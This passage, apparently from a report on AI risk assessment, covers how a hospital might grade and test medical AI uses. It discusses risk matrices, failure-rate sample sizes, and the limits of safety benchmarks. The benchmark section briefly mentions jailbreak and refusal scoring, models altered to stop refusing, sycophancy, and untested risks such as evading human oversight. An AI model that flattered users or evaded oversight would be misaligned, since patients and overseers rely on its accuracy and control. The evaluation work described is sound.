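| A, with a doctor comparing every draft with the record | Low | High | Medium | Information, directive where it covers future treatment; severe consequences, but clinicians read it |
| A, with doctors signing unread drafts | High | High | High | Same activity; severe consequences, with no effective check before the letter goes out |
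| B, with a nurse reading a sample the next day | High | High | High | Action-directing information; severe consequences, and a patient reads it |
| B, with a nurse approving any advice to stay at home | Low for that advice | High | Medium for that advice | Action-directing information; severe consequences, but a nurse reads the riskiest advice first |

The four rows differ only in their checks. The decision consequence is high in all of them because, although most mistakes in a discharge summary are harmless, leaving out a blood thinner or listing ten times the right dose could kill someone.

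In the last row, the nurse must approve advice to stay at home but not advice to call an ambulance, because a patient having a heart attack shouldn't have to wait for approval. This guards against the more dangerous error, but the app could still send too many people to hospital. The nurse also sees only what the patient typed. If the patient didn't mention the pain in their left arm, the nurse may approve the wrong advice for the same reason the app gave it.

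### When a human check is only nominal

A check reduces model influence only if the person doing it would reach a different answer when the model is wrong. Microsoft's *Appropriate reliance on GenAI* (2024) defines appropriate reliance as accepting correct outputs and rejecting incorrect ones. A doctor who signs everything accepts the incorrect outputs too, so that review does not reduce the model's influence.

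There is some evidence that clinicians defer to AI even after forming their own view. *The unseen risk of generative AI in healthcare*, published by BCS, a British professional body for computing, describes a study in which clinicians decided against treating an invented patient and an AI model then recommended treatment. Nearly two thirds changed their decision to match the model's. This alone doesn't show that the check failed, since the model's recommendation might have been right. A more worrying finding is that AI help improved accuracy by up to 2.9% when its output was correct and reduced it by up to 11.3% when its output was wrong. If both maximum figures applied to the same task, the AI would have to be right more than about 80% of the time for its help to improve accuracy overall.

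The effect on Use A could be large. Suppose the hospital produces 100,000 drafts and 1% of them contain a dangerous error. If doctors catch 90% of those errors, 100 dangerous letters go out, but if they catch only 20%, 800 do. The paperwork wouldn't show the difference, because a doctor would have signed every letter in both cases.

A hospital could estimate the catch rate by planting known errors in some drafts, with a safeguard to stop them reaching patients, and counting how many the doctors find. Without this kind of measurement, a rating of "low influence" is a guess about how people behave. The catch rate may also fall as the model improves, because a doctor who has found nothing wrong in the last two hundred drafts will probably read the next one less closely.

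### Can a matrix rank risks correctly?

A more basic objection to grading risk this way is that a risk matrix, a table that combines a rating for frequency with a rating for severity, can give a higher rating to a smaller risk. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) shows this mathematically. It also finds that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases fewer than 10%.

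Risk is usually defined as probability multiplied by severity, but a risk matrix can give the smaller of two risks the higher rating. For example, a matrix might score probability and severity from 0 to 1, divide each scale at 0.5, and rate a hazard low-risk if both values are low, medium if one is high, and high if both are. It would rate a hazard with a probability of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35 as low-risk, and one with a probability of 0.7 and a severity of 0.05 as medium-risk. The first hazard's risk is 0.14, four times the second's 0.035.

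In both of these cases the probability and severity add up to 0.75. If every hazard followed that pattern, with the worse ones always rarer, every medium-rated hazard would carry less risk than every low-rated one. Choosing at random between a low-rated and a medium-rated hazard would then work better than following the ratings. This pattern is simplified, but severe harms are often rarer than mild ones, partly because people work harder to prevent them.

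More cells would help, but they can't remove the problem. On a chart of probability against severity, points of equal risk lie along a downward-sloping curve, while the edges of the cells are horizontal and vertical. Some curves will therefore always cut across cells with different ratings. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post, goes through Cox's proof of what is still possible. Cox imposes three conditions:

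1. Every risk in the top category is larger than every risk in the bottom one.
2. A small increase in probability and severity never takes a hazard straight from the bottom category to the top.
3. Equal risks get equal ratings, at least in the top and bottom categories.

With three categories, only one three-by-three matrix meets all three conditions. Its left column and bottom row are low, its top right cell is high, and the remaining three cells are medium.

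The FDA's vial example doesn't fit this pattern. It combines low influence with high consequence, which would put it in an outer row or column, so it would be low under Cox's conditions, but the FDA rates it medium. This would be a mistake only if influence and consequence multiply like probability and severity, which the FDA doesn't claim. Also, the FDA uses the grade to decide how much evidence to ask for, so a grade that is somewhat too high mainly means extra testing for the company. A grade that is too low is more serious, and Cox's work doesn't guarantee that this won't happen.

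In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) tested the objection on real data about 12 infections that can spread through blood transfusions in Canada. Severity and frequency were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81), the condition that worried Cox. Even so, the matrix correctly separated low from medium risks for the actual infections. It produced wrong rankings only after the researchers added invented hazards to fill a gap in the data. However, risks within the "low" category differed by a factor of 1,000. The researchers concluded that people should keep using matrices, but only as one input to decisions.

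I think this is roughly the right conclusion for AI too.

A hospital can use three risk levels to see that Use B needs much more evidence than Use A, but not to choose between two versions of Use B that are both rated high.

Raters also disagree. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, on methods at the European Food Safety Authority, cites a 2013 study by Bull and Watt in which different people reached vastly different evaluations with risk matrices. It proposes defining each level clearly, preferably with numbers. For Use A, "low influence" could mean that doctors catch at least 95% of planted dosing errors. Two assessors could still disagree about whether 95% is the right figure, but they would mean the same thing by "low influence".

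### Vague axes and abrupt lines

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation whose members include device makers and AI developers, supports using two axes but has several complaints about the 2026 grid. It says manufacturers and FDA reviewers have no consistent basis for placing a device on the grid, because the line between non-directive and action-directing information is not obvious. It wants objective criteria and worked examples. It also fears that a small difference in how a company describes a device could move the device into another category and greatly increase the regulatory burden. Companies might then design products around the category lines instead of the risks.

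The FDA has a partial answer to the second complaint. The law firm Wilson Sonsini explains that the grid is a heuristic and by design does not set a device's legal class or any binding requirement for evidence, so a company currently faces no consequences if its product crosses a line. But the complaint will matter more if the FDA specifies how much evidence each region of the grid needs. It hasn't done so yet, though it has suggested that the amount could depend on a device's risk profile.

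Satisfying both complaints at once would also be hard. Objective criteria make placement predictable, but they create a line that a company can design around. Treating directiveness as a continuum, as the FDA does, avoids the line but leaves more to judgement. One compromise would be to publish many worked examples and increase the evidence required gradually between them, so that a disputed placement changes the requirements only a little.

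The Chamber also argues that the FDA should not presume a function is riskier just because a patient reads the output. It contrasts a tool that gives patients information to discuss at a future appointment with one that recommends changing a medicine immediately. This is a good point, and it suggests grading the whole path from output to action, including who reviews the output and how urgent the decision is. But it doesn't justify a lower risk grade for Use B, where the patient may act within minutes and nobody else is involved.

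### The number of uses

Neither scheme has an axis for how many people use the system. If a symptom app causes serious harm in 1 of every 100,000 conversations, a hospital with 20,000 conversations a year can expect one such harm every five years. A national service with 10 million conversations a year can expect 100 a year. Both uses have the same model influence, decision consequence, and place on the 2026 grid.

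Ordinary risk matrices can have a similar problem. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) gives an example based on a US military standard. One-ounce leaks that occur five times an hour add up to 52.5 pounds in a week, yet the matrix rates them lower than a single 10-pound leak. For AI, the equivalent of the small leak might be unnecessary advice to go to hospital. This does little harm to most people who receive it, but if it occurred in 2% of 10 million conversations, it could send 200,000 people to emergency departments that other patients need.

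One reply is that the benefits also grow with use. Suppose that patients who decide for themselves come to serious harm in 3 of every 100,000 cases. The national app would then cause 100 harms, compared with 300 without it, and limiting its use would lead to more harm. Wilson Sonsini notes that the FDA is asking whether it should sometimes compare a device with the care people would probably get without it. On this view, whether a use is acceptable depends on its rate of harm compared with the alternative, and the number of users only multiplies the net benefit or harm.

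That reply works if the rates are known and stable, but before release they are usually neither. Unlike a thousand nurses, a thousand copies of one model may all make the same mistake, so a fault introduced in an update could reach every user before anyone notices. Having more users also justifies spending more to find rare harms, because the cost of each test is spread over more conversations and a missed fault hurts more people.

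A company can take scale into account without a new grid. The UK National Health Service criteria that Vatanpour and colleagues adapted include the number of patients affected in the severity rating. Or the company could record the expected number of uses and harms per year beside the grade, and set a level of use at which it must grade the system again. If the hospital licensed the app in Use B to 500 other hospitals, the app would need a new assessment even if its software hadn't changed.

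## How much testing a given risk requires

A risk grade of "medium" or "high" doesn't determine a sample size. The FDA has no table for converting grades into sample sizes, and according to Wilson Sonsini, the agency used its 2026 discussion paper on generative AI to ask the public how developers should choose them. For now, a developer has to choose the highest failure rate that is acceptable for the use and how confident to be that the true rate is lower.

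It helps to start from the harm and work backwards. Suppose that doctors who write discharge summaries by hand send out 100 dangerous letters in every 100,000, and the hospital wants the drafting tool (Use A) to do no worse. If doctors catch 90% of the dangerous errors in the tool's drafts, up to 1,000 of every 100,000 drafts can contain one, or 1 in 100. If they catch only 20%, the limit drops to 1 in 800. It takes more testing to show that the tool meets the lower limit, so the amount of testing depends on how well doctors check the drafts.

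For the symptom app (Use B), suppose 1,000 of the hospital's 20,000 conversations a year (5%) are emergencies. A limit of 1 missed emergency in 1,000 would allow about one a year. With the same share of emergencies and the same limit, a national service with 10 million conversations a year could miss 500, so its operator would probably want a stricter limit.

### The bound for a clean run

Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of cases, and a tester draws n cases independently and at random. The system passes each case with probability 1 − p, and passes all n with probability (1 − p)^n. A system that fails 1% of the time has a 37% chance of passing 100 cases in a row, so passing 100 cases is weak evidence that the failure rate is below 1%. The same system's chance of passing 299 in a row is just under 5%.

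The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which a clean run would have had exactly a 5% chance. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and that of 0.05 is close to −3, so the limit is roughly 3/n. Drug-safety specialists call this shortcut the rule of three. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive the exact version, which also works at other confidence levels, with 0.01 replacing 0.05 for 99% confidence.

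At 95% confidence, showing that Use A meets its limit of 1 harmful error in 100 summaries therefore requires 299 test summaries with no harmful errors. At 99% confidence, it requires 459. If doctors catch only 20% of errors, the limit tightens to 1 in 800, which requires about 2,400 summaries at 95% confidence. Use B's limit of 1 in 1,000 requires 2,995 test emergencies with no failures at 95% confidence, or 4,603 at 99%.

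The "95%" describes the test procedure. A system whose true failure rate is exactly at the limit would pass by luck about 1 time in 20. The 95% is not the probability that a system that passed is good enough, which also depends on how likely the system was to be good enough before the test.

A very small sample can be enough for a modest decision. Carter and Woolson use the example of cisplatin, a cancer drug that permanently damages hearing in up to 31% of patients at one dose. If seven patients also take a protective treatment and none loses hearing, researchers can conclude with 90% confidence that the rate with the treatment is below 31%. That may justify a larger trial, but a quarter of patients could still lose hearing with the treatment. Carter and Woolson warn against treating such a result as proof that a therapy is harmless.

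The number of possible inputs doesn't appear in the formula, so a wider range of inputs doesn't require more test cases to estimate an overall failure rate, just as an opinion poll doesn't need more respondents in a larger country. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* quotes the FDA's concern that the range of inputs and outputs "may be too large for such testing to be practical." For an overall failure rate, the hard part is drawing cases that resemble future use. A random sample also contains few unusual cases, so it gives little information about how the system handles them.

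### When failures appear

Most AI systems will fail at least once in a few hundred cases. The system can still meet its limit, but the tester needs a larger sample. These are the sample sizes at 95% confidence:

| Failures in the sample | Cases needed for a limit of 1 in 100 | Cases needed for a limit of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 473 | about 4,740 |
| 2 | 628 | about 6,290 |
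| 3 | 773 | about 7,750 |

The tester has to choose a row before starting. Someone who plans for 299 cases, sees one failure and then adds 174 more has given the system two chances to pass, so the real confidence is below 95%.

The test in the first row requires the fewest cases, but good systems often fail it. A system that makes a harmful error in 1 of 1,000 summaries has a tenth of the error rate that Use A allows, yet it has about a 26% chance of making at least one such error in 299 cases. If the hospital tests 773 summaries and allows three failures, the same system passes about 99% of the time.

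The required sample grows sharply as the true rate gets closer to the limit. *How many to sample?*, a guide to monitoring animal welfare, calculates that for an outcome with a true rate of 5%, an expected upper limit of 7.5% at 95% confidence takes 312 cases, while one of 5.5% takes 5,711. A developer can therefore greatly reduce testing by building a system whose true rate is well below the limit.

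### Finding enough emergencies

Use B's limit applies to emergencies, which are only 5% of conversations. A tester who drew conversations at random would need about 60,000 of them, or three years of the app's traffic, to find 2,995 emergencies. Counting all conversations as test cases would be misleading, because an app that told everybody to stay at home would be right 95% of the time and miss every emergency. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that a count of failures means little until the evaluator defines the opportunities for failure.

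Testers therefore enrich the sample by including more emergencies than a random draw would. The hospital could take 2,995 past emergencies from its records and reconstruct what each patient might have typed. This reduces the number of test conversations by about 95%, but it has several drawbacks.

One drawback of an enriched sample is that it doesn't show how often the app's alerts will be correct in ordinary use. Suppose the app catches nearly every emergency but also sends 20% of other patients to hospital. In a test with equal numbers of emergencies and other cases, about 83% of its alerts would be real emergencies, compared with only about 21% in ordinary use. The hospital also needs a separate sample of ordinary conversations to measure false alarms.

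The test can also contain the wrong mix of emergencies. Hospital records leave out people who stayed at home, so they probably include too few emergencies with vague symptoms. Suppose 1 in 10 real emergencies has vague symptoms, and the app misses 1% of these and none of the others. Its true miss rate is 1 in 1,000. If only 1 in 50 emergencies in the test has vague symptoms, the measured miss rate will be about 1 in 5,000, and the app will appear five times safer than it is.

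The same arithmetic applies within subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out for age and sex in drug trials. If a tenth of the 2,995 emergencies are in Spanish, a test with no failures supports an upper limit of only about 1 in 100 on the failure rate for Spanish speakers. The hospital would need about 2,700 more Spanish emergencies to support the same limit for them as for all users.

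### Reactors and driverless cars

Industrial safety engineers have long used numerical limits of this kind. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs) for safety functions such as an emergency shutdown. Functions that act only on rare demands have a limit on failures per demand, and those that run continuously have a limit on dangerous failures per hour. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, calculates how much failure-free operation would support each level at 95% confidence:

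| Level | Failures per demand must be below | Clean demands | Failures per hour must be below | Clean hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | 30 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million |

Use B's limit equals the SIL 3 threshold, but meeting it wouldn't qualify the app for a SIL. The engineering firm itemis explains that the figures apply to random hardware failures, and that the standard covers specification and software faults through requirements for the development process. Ladkin doesn't necessarily accept that distinction. A software fault is always present but causes a failure only when an input triggers it, so the software still has a failure rate for a given mix of inputs.

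The third edition of the standard may bring AI into its scope. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected date. The draft on the website of BSI, the British standards body, includes some AI software, in some cases with additional requirements from a separate document.

Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station is an example of this kind of testing working well. *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2020) reports that the station's computerised protection system went through 5,000 simulated demands to support a claim, at 99% confidence, that it would fail on at most 1 in 1,000 demands. The system was well suited to this testing because engineers could list the events that would trigger it, such as a pump failure or a loss of coolant. They could also recognise a failure easily, since the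 right response was a reactor shutdown. The software returned to the same starting state after each shutdown, which kept the tests independent. In contrast, the hospital can't list every message that patients might send to Use B, and doctors may disagree about the right answer.

Driving is even harder to test because deaths are rare per mile. In 2013, US drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research institute RAND, that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher than human drivers'. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

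That is the best case, with no deaths. To show that the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it existed, the fleet would need to drive about 11 billion miles, which would take 500 years. Reported injuries are much more common than deaths, so 3.9 million injury-free miles, or two months of driving, would be enough to show that the injury rate was no higher than for human drivers. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving alone can't establish the cars' safety with respect to deaths and injuries before they go on sale, because real cars won't have a perfect record.

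### Choosing an acceptance criterion

An acceptance criterion is the threshold a system must meet, and the developer fixes it before testing. For Use B, it might be a miss rate below 1 in 1,000 emergencies, at 95% confidence. The test would use messages like those discharged patients send, and two emergency doctors would decide which cases are emergencies. The criterion also needs a limit on false alarms, because otherwise an app that sent everyone to hospital would pass.

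Tightening one of the two limits usually makes the other harder to meet. Innolitics describes an authorised device that checks skin lesions for cancer. It had to catch more than 90% of cancers and caught 95.5%, but it correctly cleared only 20.7% of harmless lesions. The justification was that missing a cancer is much worse than a false alarm, and that doctors use the device alongside their own examination. However, the device caught only 82.8% of melanomas, the most dangerous of the cancers listed. A device can meet a criterion for all skin cancers together and still perform poorly on the most dangerous type, so the worst failures need their own criterion.

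Lenz argues that acceptance criteria should follow from a product's design requirements, and complains that the FDA's 2026 paper doesn't explain how to write such requirements for a product whose outputs vary. The complaint is fair, though the FDA does discuss what to compare a system with. DHInsights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) quotes two of the FDA's options: a panel of qualified clinicians whose consensus reflects the standard of care, and "a median clinician in practice." A third option is the care people would get without the device.

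The choice of comparison can change the amount of testing tenfold. Suppose, for illustration, that expert doctors reading the same messages would miss 1% of emergencies, nurses on an ordinary telephone line would miss 3%, and patients deciding alone would stay at home in 10%. Catching 299 emergencies out of 299 would show that the app was better than the experts. Catching 99 out of 99 would show that it was better than the nurses, and 29 out of 29 that it was better than no help.

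The right comparator is usually whatever the system will replace. If patients currently have nobody to ask, "no help" is a reasonable comparator. If the hospital plans to close its nurse line when the app opens, the app has to do at least as well as the nurses. The same problem arose with AIM-NASH, the liver biopsy tool, which matched individual pathologists but would replace a panel. In the hospital example, the limit of 1 in 1,000 is stricter than all three comparators, so insisting on it could keep a useful app away from patients who have nothing better. The hospital might still insist on it because one faulty update could affect every patient at once.

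Developers also have an incentive to pick an easy comparator. Koopman (2025) warns in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that driverless-car companies can compare their cars' low-risk driving with human averages that include high-risk driving. Average human driving is also a fairly weak standard because it includes drunk driving. Brookings' *The evolving safety and policy challenges of self-driving cars* cites Koopman's estimate that unimpaired drivers go perhaps 200 million miles between deaths. Showing that a car matches them would take about 600 million failure-free miles, instead of the 275 million needed for the average driver.

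All these calculations treat the comparator's failure rate as known. If the hospital has to estimate how often nurses miss emergencies, that estimate has its own margin of error, and the comparison needs more cases. Some bad outcomes would also happen without the system. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of an inhaled painkiller, had a planned sample of 1,250 patients, the number its researchers considered feasible within two years. If none of them had liver problems, the study would have put the rate below 2.4 per 1,000, at 95% confidence. But the researchers expected about 16 patients to have them, so they added a control group to help tell whether the drug was responsible.

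### What breaks the arithmetic

The formula works only if the test cases are independent. Suppose the hospital tests Use A on 300 summaries, ten from each of 30 patients, and the tool tends to get all of a patient's summaries right or all of them wrong. The test then contains closer to 30 independent cases than 300, and a clean result supports a limit of about 10%, not 1%. Running the same case many times doesn't solve this, because it doesn't add new patients. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) notes that the same input can produce different outputs, so repeated runs do show how consistent the tool is on that case.

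The test cases also have to match future use very closely. Ladkin gives the example of software that enters a maintenance mode when it receives a particular combination of inputs. The records of past use contain no such combination, so they show no failures. If the combination occasionally occurs in a new application, the software will fail there, even though the inputs are otherwise identical. A language model might similarly fail on a phrase that only one clinic uses.

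Grader errors matter as much as system errors. If a grader notices only half of the harmful errors in Use A's summaries, the hospital needs 598 apparently clean cases instead of 299. This assumes that the grader misses errors at random. If the grader checks what is in the summary but never looks for what is missing, no number of cases will reveal omitted medicines. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were whenever a study reports no adverse events. Graders can also flag errors that aren't there. If this happens in 1% of error-free summaries, a perfect tool would have only about a 5% chance of getting 299 clean results in a row, so a second person should review every apparent failure.

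Using another language model as the grader makes large samples affordable. According to Innolitics, the FDA's discussion paper would still require such a grader to be independent of both the company and the model's developer. Innolitics recommends checking the grader against human graders on part of the sample. This check is important for rare errors, but it also needs a large enough sample. If the human-graded part contains only five harmful errors, it gives a very rough estimate of what share the grading model catches.

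Tuning on the test set is probably the easiest mistake to make. A developer finds two failures in 299 cases, rewrites the instructions, runs the same cases again and gets a clean result. This shows only that the system can now handle those 299 cases. Bishop and Povyakalo describe a stricter practice for nuclear software, in which engineers correct any failure and then start the whole test again. Even using new cases each time doesn't fully protect the result. If a developer tries 20 versions whose failure rates are all exactly at the limit, the chance that at least one will pass by luck is 64%. Someone outside the development team should therefore hold the final test cases and count the attempts.

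Rare, severe failures are the hardest to test for. A limit of 1 harmful error in 100 summaries applies to all harmful errors, from a missing follow-up appointment to a fatal dose. If the hospital wants fatal errors to occur in fewer than 1 in 100,000 summaries, it needs about 300,000 test cases with no fatal errors. At ten minutes each, checking them would take a doctor 50,000 hours, compared with about 50 hours for the original 299.

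### When the sample is out of reach

If the hospital can't test 300,000 drafts, it can change the system or the use so that it needs to prove less by testing. For example, it could narrow Use B by adding a filter that sends anyone who mentions chest pain straight to an emergency number, so the model would never decide those cases. The hospital would then need to know how often the filter recognises chest pain, including in messages like "there's an elephant sitting on me". That would move part of the testing from the model to the filter, which is at least simpler to test.

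Design limits can remove some failures. In Use A, ordinary software could copy the medication list from the record, leaving the model to write only the rest of the letter. The model could then not change a dose in the list, although it might contradict the list elsewhere, and the record itself could be wrong. Innolitics describes a similar design in UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025. A language model conducts the conversation, but a fixed protocol determines what happens. Engineers can check such a protocol line by line, but they still have to test whether the model passes the patient's answers to it correctly.

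The failure rates of two checks can be multiplied only if the checks fail independently. Suppose the hospital adds a second model to Use B that can overrule advice to stay at home, and each model alone handles 3,000 emergencies without a miss. Each result supports an upper limit of about 1 in 1,000 on that model's miss rate. If the models failed independently, the hospital could claim 1 in a million for the pair. Bishop and Povyakalo show that without this assumption the hospital can only add the two sets of tests together, which gives a limit of 3/6,000, or 1 in 2,000. In the worst case, both models fail on the same messages. This is plausible for two language models trained on similar text, and a nurse who sees only the same message may also miss some of the same emergencies. To claim a rate lower than 1 in 2,000, the hospital would need to test the pair together or show that they fail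 on different cases.

Evidence from earlier use can also reduce the sample needed. If another hospital has already recorded 2,000 emergencies without a miss, the first hospital might need only 995 more. But the 2,000 count in full only if the other hospital used the same system, received the same mix of messages and would have noticed any misses. Koopman warns that each software update can invalidate evidence from earlier driving, and the same may be true of an update to a language model.

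Aviation and nuclear power have never relied on testing alone. Ladkin (2016) notes in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* that showing statistically that flight-control software meets its target would require data from the operating lifetime of a whole fleet. For nuclear safety systems, British regulators require evidence of high-quality development as well as independent tests. Developers of AI systems can provide some of this evidence for the filters, protocols and other ordinary software around a model. They can't yet provide it in the same form for the model's weights, so the hospital has more reason not to let the model make the most dangerous decisions.

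## What general safety benchmarks measure

Before a hospital collects thousands of its own test cases, it can read the safety benchmark scores that developers publish for many of their models, which takes little effort. What it can learn from a score about the discharge summaries in Use A or the symptom app in Use B depends on how the testers produced that score.

### From prompts to a score

To produce a benchmark score, testers choose a set of prompts, send them to a model in some configuration, grade each response, and combine the grades into one number. The StrongREJECT score, for example, is the average grade a model receives on a set of requests it should refuse. A second language model grades each response from 0 to 1, based on whether the first model refused and, if it didn't, how specific and convincing its answer was.

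Benchmark prompts are rarely a sample of what a particular product's users will type. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 68% used isolated, single exchanges. Such a test would not include a patient who first mentions chest pain in the fifth message.

General safety benchmarks usually test the model alone, without the instructions, filters and tools of a finished product. Such a test of the model in Use B would leave out the filter that shows patients the emergency number. The score could therefore understate the product's safety, but a product's other parts can also introduce new failures.

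The grader normally sees only the text of the response, not what happens when someone acts on it. A discharge summary that omits a blood thinner can still read well, so the grader may miss the omission.

Combining the grades loses more information, because a pass-fail scale counts a minor failure the same as a fatal one. Yu and colleagues found that 79% of the benchmarks relied mainly or entirely on the share of passes and failures, and that only 36 of the 210 distinguished between levels of severity.

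An average also weights each kind of harm by how many prompts the benchmark's makers wrote about it, not by how often people make such requests. Yu and colleagues give the example of an older model, Claude 3 Haiku, which failed to refuse 2.2% of a benchmark's self-harm requests and 4.9% of its hate requests, about twice the rate. But in a large collection of real chatbot conversations, hate requests were nearly three times as common as self-harm requests. If real requests are as hard to refuse as the benchmark's, the model would fail to refuse about six times as many hate requests as self-harm requests in actual use.

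### Construct validity

Nobody can directly observe a model's safety or honesty, or a person's intelligence or personality. Psychologists call such qualities constructs, and a test's construct validity is the extent to which it measures the construct its makers claim it measures.

Researchers can check whether a benchmark measures what it is meant to measure by comparing its scores with those from other tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains, using the example of mathematical reasoning, that scores on different benchmarks for the same quality should rise and fall together (convergent validity). They should also be less closely related to scores on tests of other qualities (discriminant validity). If a privacy benchmark ranks models exactly as a spelling test does, it probably isn't measuring privacy.

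*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the benchmark papers defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as is common for terms like "harmlessness". Only 53.4% gave evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

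One of their examples is a mathematics exam taken without a calculator. The exam's writers choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model that does well on it may still fail with larger numbers. Medical exam questions could mislead a hospital in a similar way, because they usually describe a patient completely and in a sensible order, which few users of the app in Use B will do.

The review mostly covers benchmarks of ability, and only 8.1% of its benchmarks concerned alignment. Its percentages are approximate, because pairs of reviewers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately. A benchmark without published evidence of validity may still be valid, but the buyer has to work out why a good score should matter for their own use.

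### Which risks the questions cover

In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) examined how well six benchmarks cover the capabilities and tendencies listed in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models. A language model sorted 194,955 questions from the benchmarks into these categories, after the researchers had checked its labels against human experts' labels on a sample of 597 questions.

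On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions were about the tendency to hallucinate (state false information as fact), and 31.2% were about unreliable performance. Only 31 questions in the whole collection were about offensive hacking, and 17 were about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. None were about evading human oversight, self-replication or automated AI research.

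The zeros describe only six benchmarks, so they are less alarming than they look. MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, supplied 59% of the questions, and a test of social bias called BBQ supplied another 30%. Nobody would expect a general-knowledge exam to test whether a model evades oversight. In their survey of developers' reports, the researchers also list a biosecurity test that OpenAI and Anthropic used, but didn't include it in the analysis. They acknowledge that developers also commission specialised outside tests, which are often confidential.

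More than 80% of the questions about hallucination came from MMLU, because the researchers counted a wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination. A developer could therefore report tens of thousands of "safety" questions that mainly test general knowledge. None of the six benchmarks tests a model on summarising a patient's record, which is the main task in Use A.

The wider survey by Yu and colleagues found a milder imbalance. Of the 210 benchmarks, 170 tested only for known risks with predefined triggers, such as a fixed list of hostile prompts. Another 33 were designed to find new variants of risks researchers already anticipated, and only two to find behaviour nobody had foreseen. About a third listed the risks they covered, so readers of the rest have to work out what is missing.

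### The effect of the system and the question format

A model can also get a different score when it is part of a larger system. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and inside three kinds of scaffold (software that organises a model's work into steps). Gringras scored 60,112 responses in the main study.

Averaged over all models and benchmarks, two of the three scaffolds lowered safety scores by less than one percentage point. The third, which splits a question among several copies of the model and merges their answers, lowered them by 7.3 points. Its effect varied widely between models. On a test of sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them), it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. A buyer therefore can't adjust a published score for the scaffold by subtracting a standard amount.

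Part of the explanation is that the third scaffold usually dropped the answer options from multiple-choice questions before passing them on. In a separate experiment, Gringras put the same questions to models with and without answer options. Scores on most of the benchmarks changed by about 5 to 20 points, rising on some and falling on others. The two formats also needed different grading methods, which may account for some of the change.

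Gringras also estimated the reliability of a single score combining the four benchmarks, on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimate was 0.251, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.879. This interval is far too wide to justify using the combined score to decide whether to release a product, though it doesn't prove that the score is worthless.

### The scorer as part of the test

In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) separated the effects of the prompts and the grading. They used five benchmarks that all draw their categories of harm from AI companies' usage policies. Each benchmark has a set of prompts and a scorer, which is the grading model together with its instructions, scale and threshold. They graded the responses to each set of prompts with all five scorers, which gave 25 combinations for each of 13 open models.

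The models answered each prompt only once, so different scorers graded exactly the same text. These are the results for the prompts of one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions:

| Scorer | What counts as unsafe | Share of responses rated unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Giving any level of answer | Over 97% |
| StrongREJECT | Not refusing, and being specific and convincing | About 45% |
| HarmEval | Raising an ethical concern | About 35% |
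| HEx-PHI | Complying with a request that breaks the usage policy | About 29% |
| JailbreakBench | Containing specific harmful details | About 12% |

These scorers use different definitions of an unsafe answer, so none of them is simply wrong. But two readers, one who sees only "97% unsafe" and one who sees only "12% unsafe", could draw opposite conclusions about the same responses.

In the study, changing the scorer moved a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did. The median standard deviation was 15.5 percentage points for scorers and 9.9 for prompts. The difference held for 8 of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call it suggestive because their sample is small. All 13 were open models, and three had been altered to stop them refusing requests, so the figures may not apply to large commercial models.

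The rankings are probably more useful to a buyer. The safest model and the two least safe ones kept roughly the same places whichever prompts and scorer the researchers used. The order in the middle was much less stable. One finance model's rank varied by nine places out of 13, and the rank of Meditron3, a medical model, varied by six. A hospital that has already rejected the obviously unsafe models would choose from this middle group.

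The results also differed by type of harm. For fraud, different benchmarks ranked the models in similar orders, with an average correlation of 0.84 (1 would mean identical rankings). For privacy, the correlation was 0.29. Within a single benchmark, the correlation between privacy rankings and rankings for other harms was higher, at 0.69. So in this study, a model's privacy score depended more on which benchmark was used than on any aspect of privacy that the benchmarks measured in common. A hospital that handles medical records should read a benchmark's privacy questions before relying on its privacy score.

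### The same answer for different people

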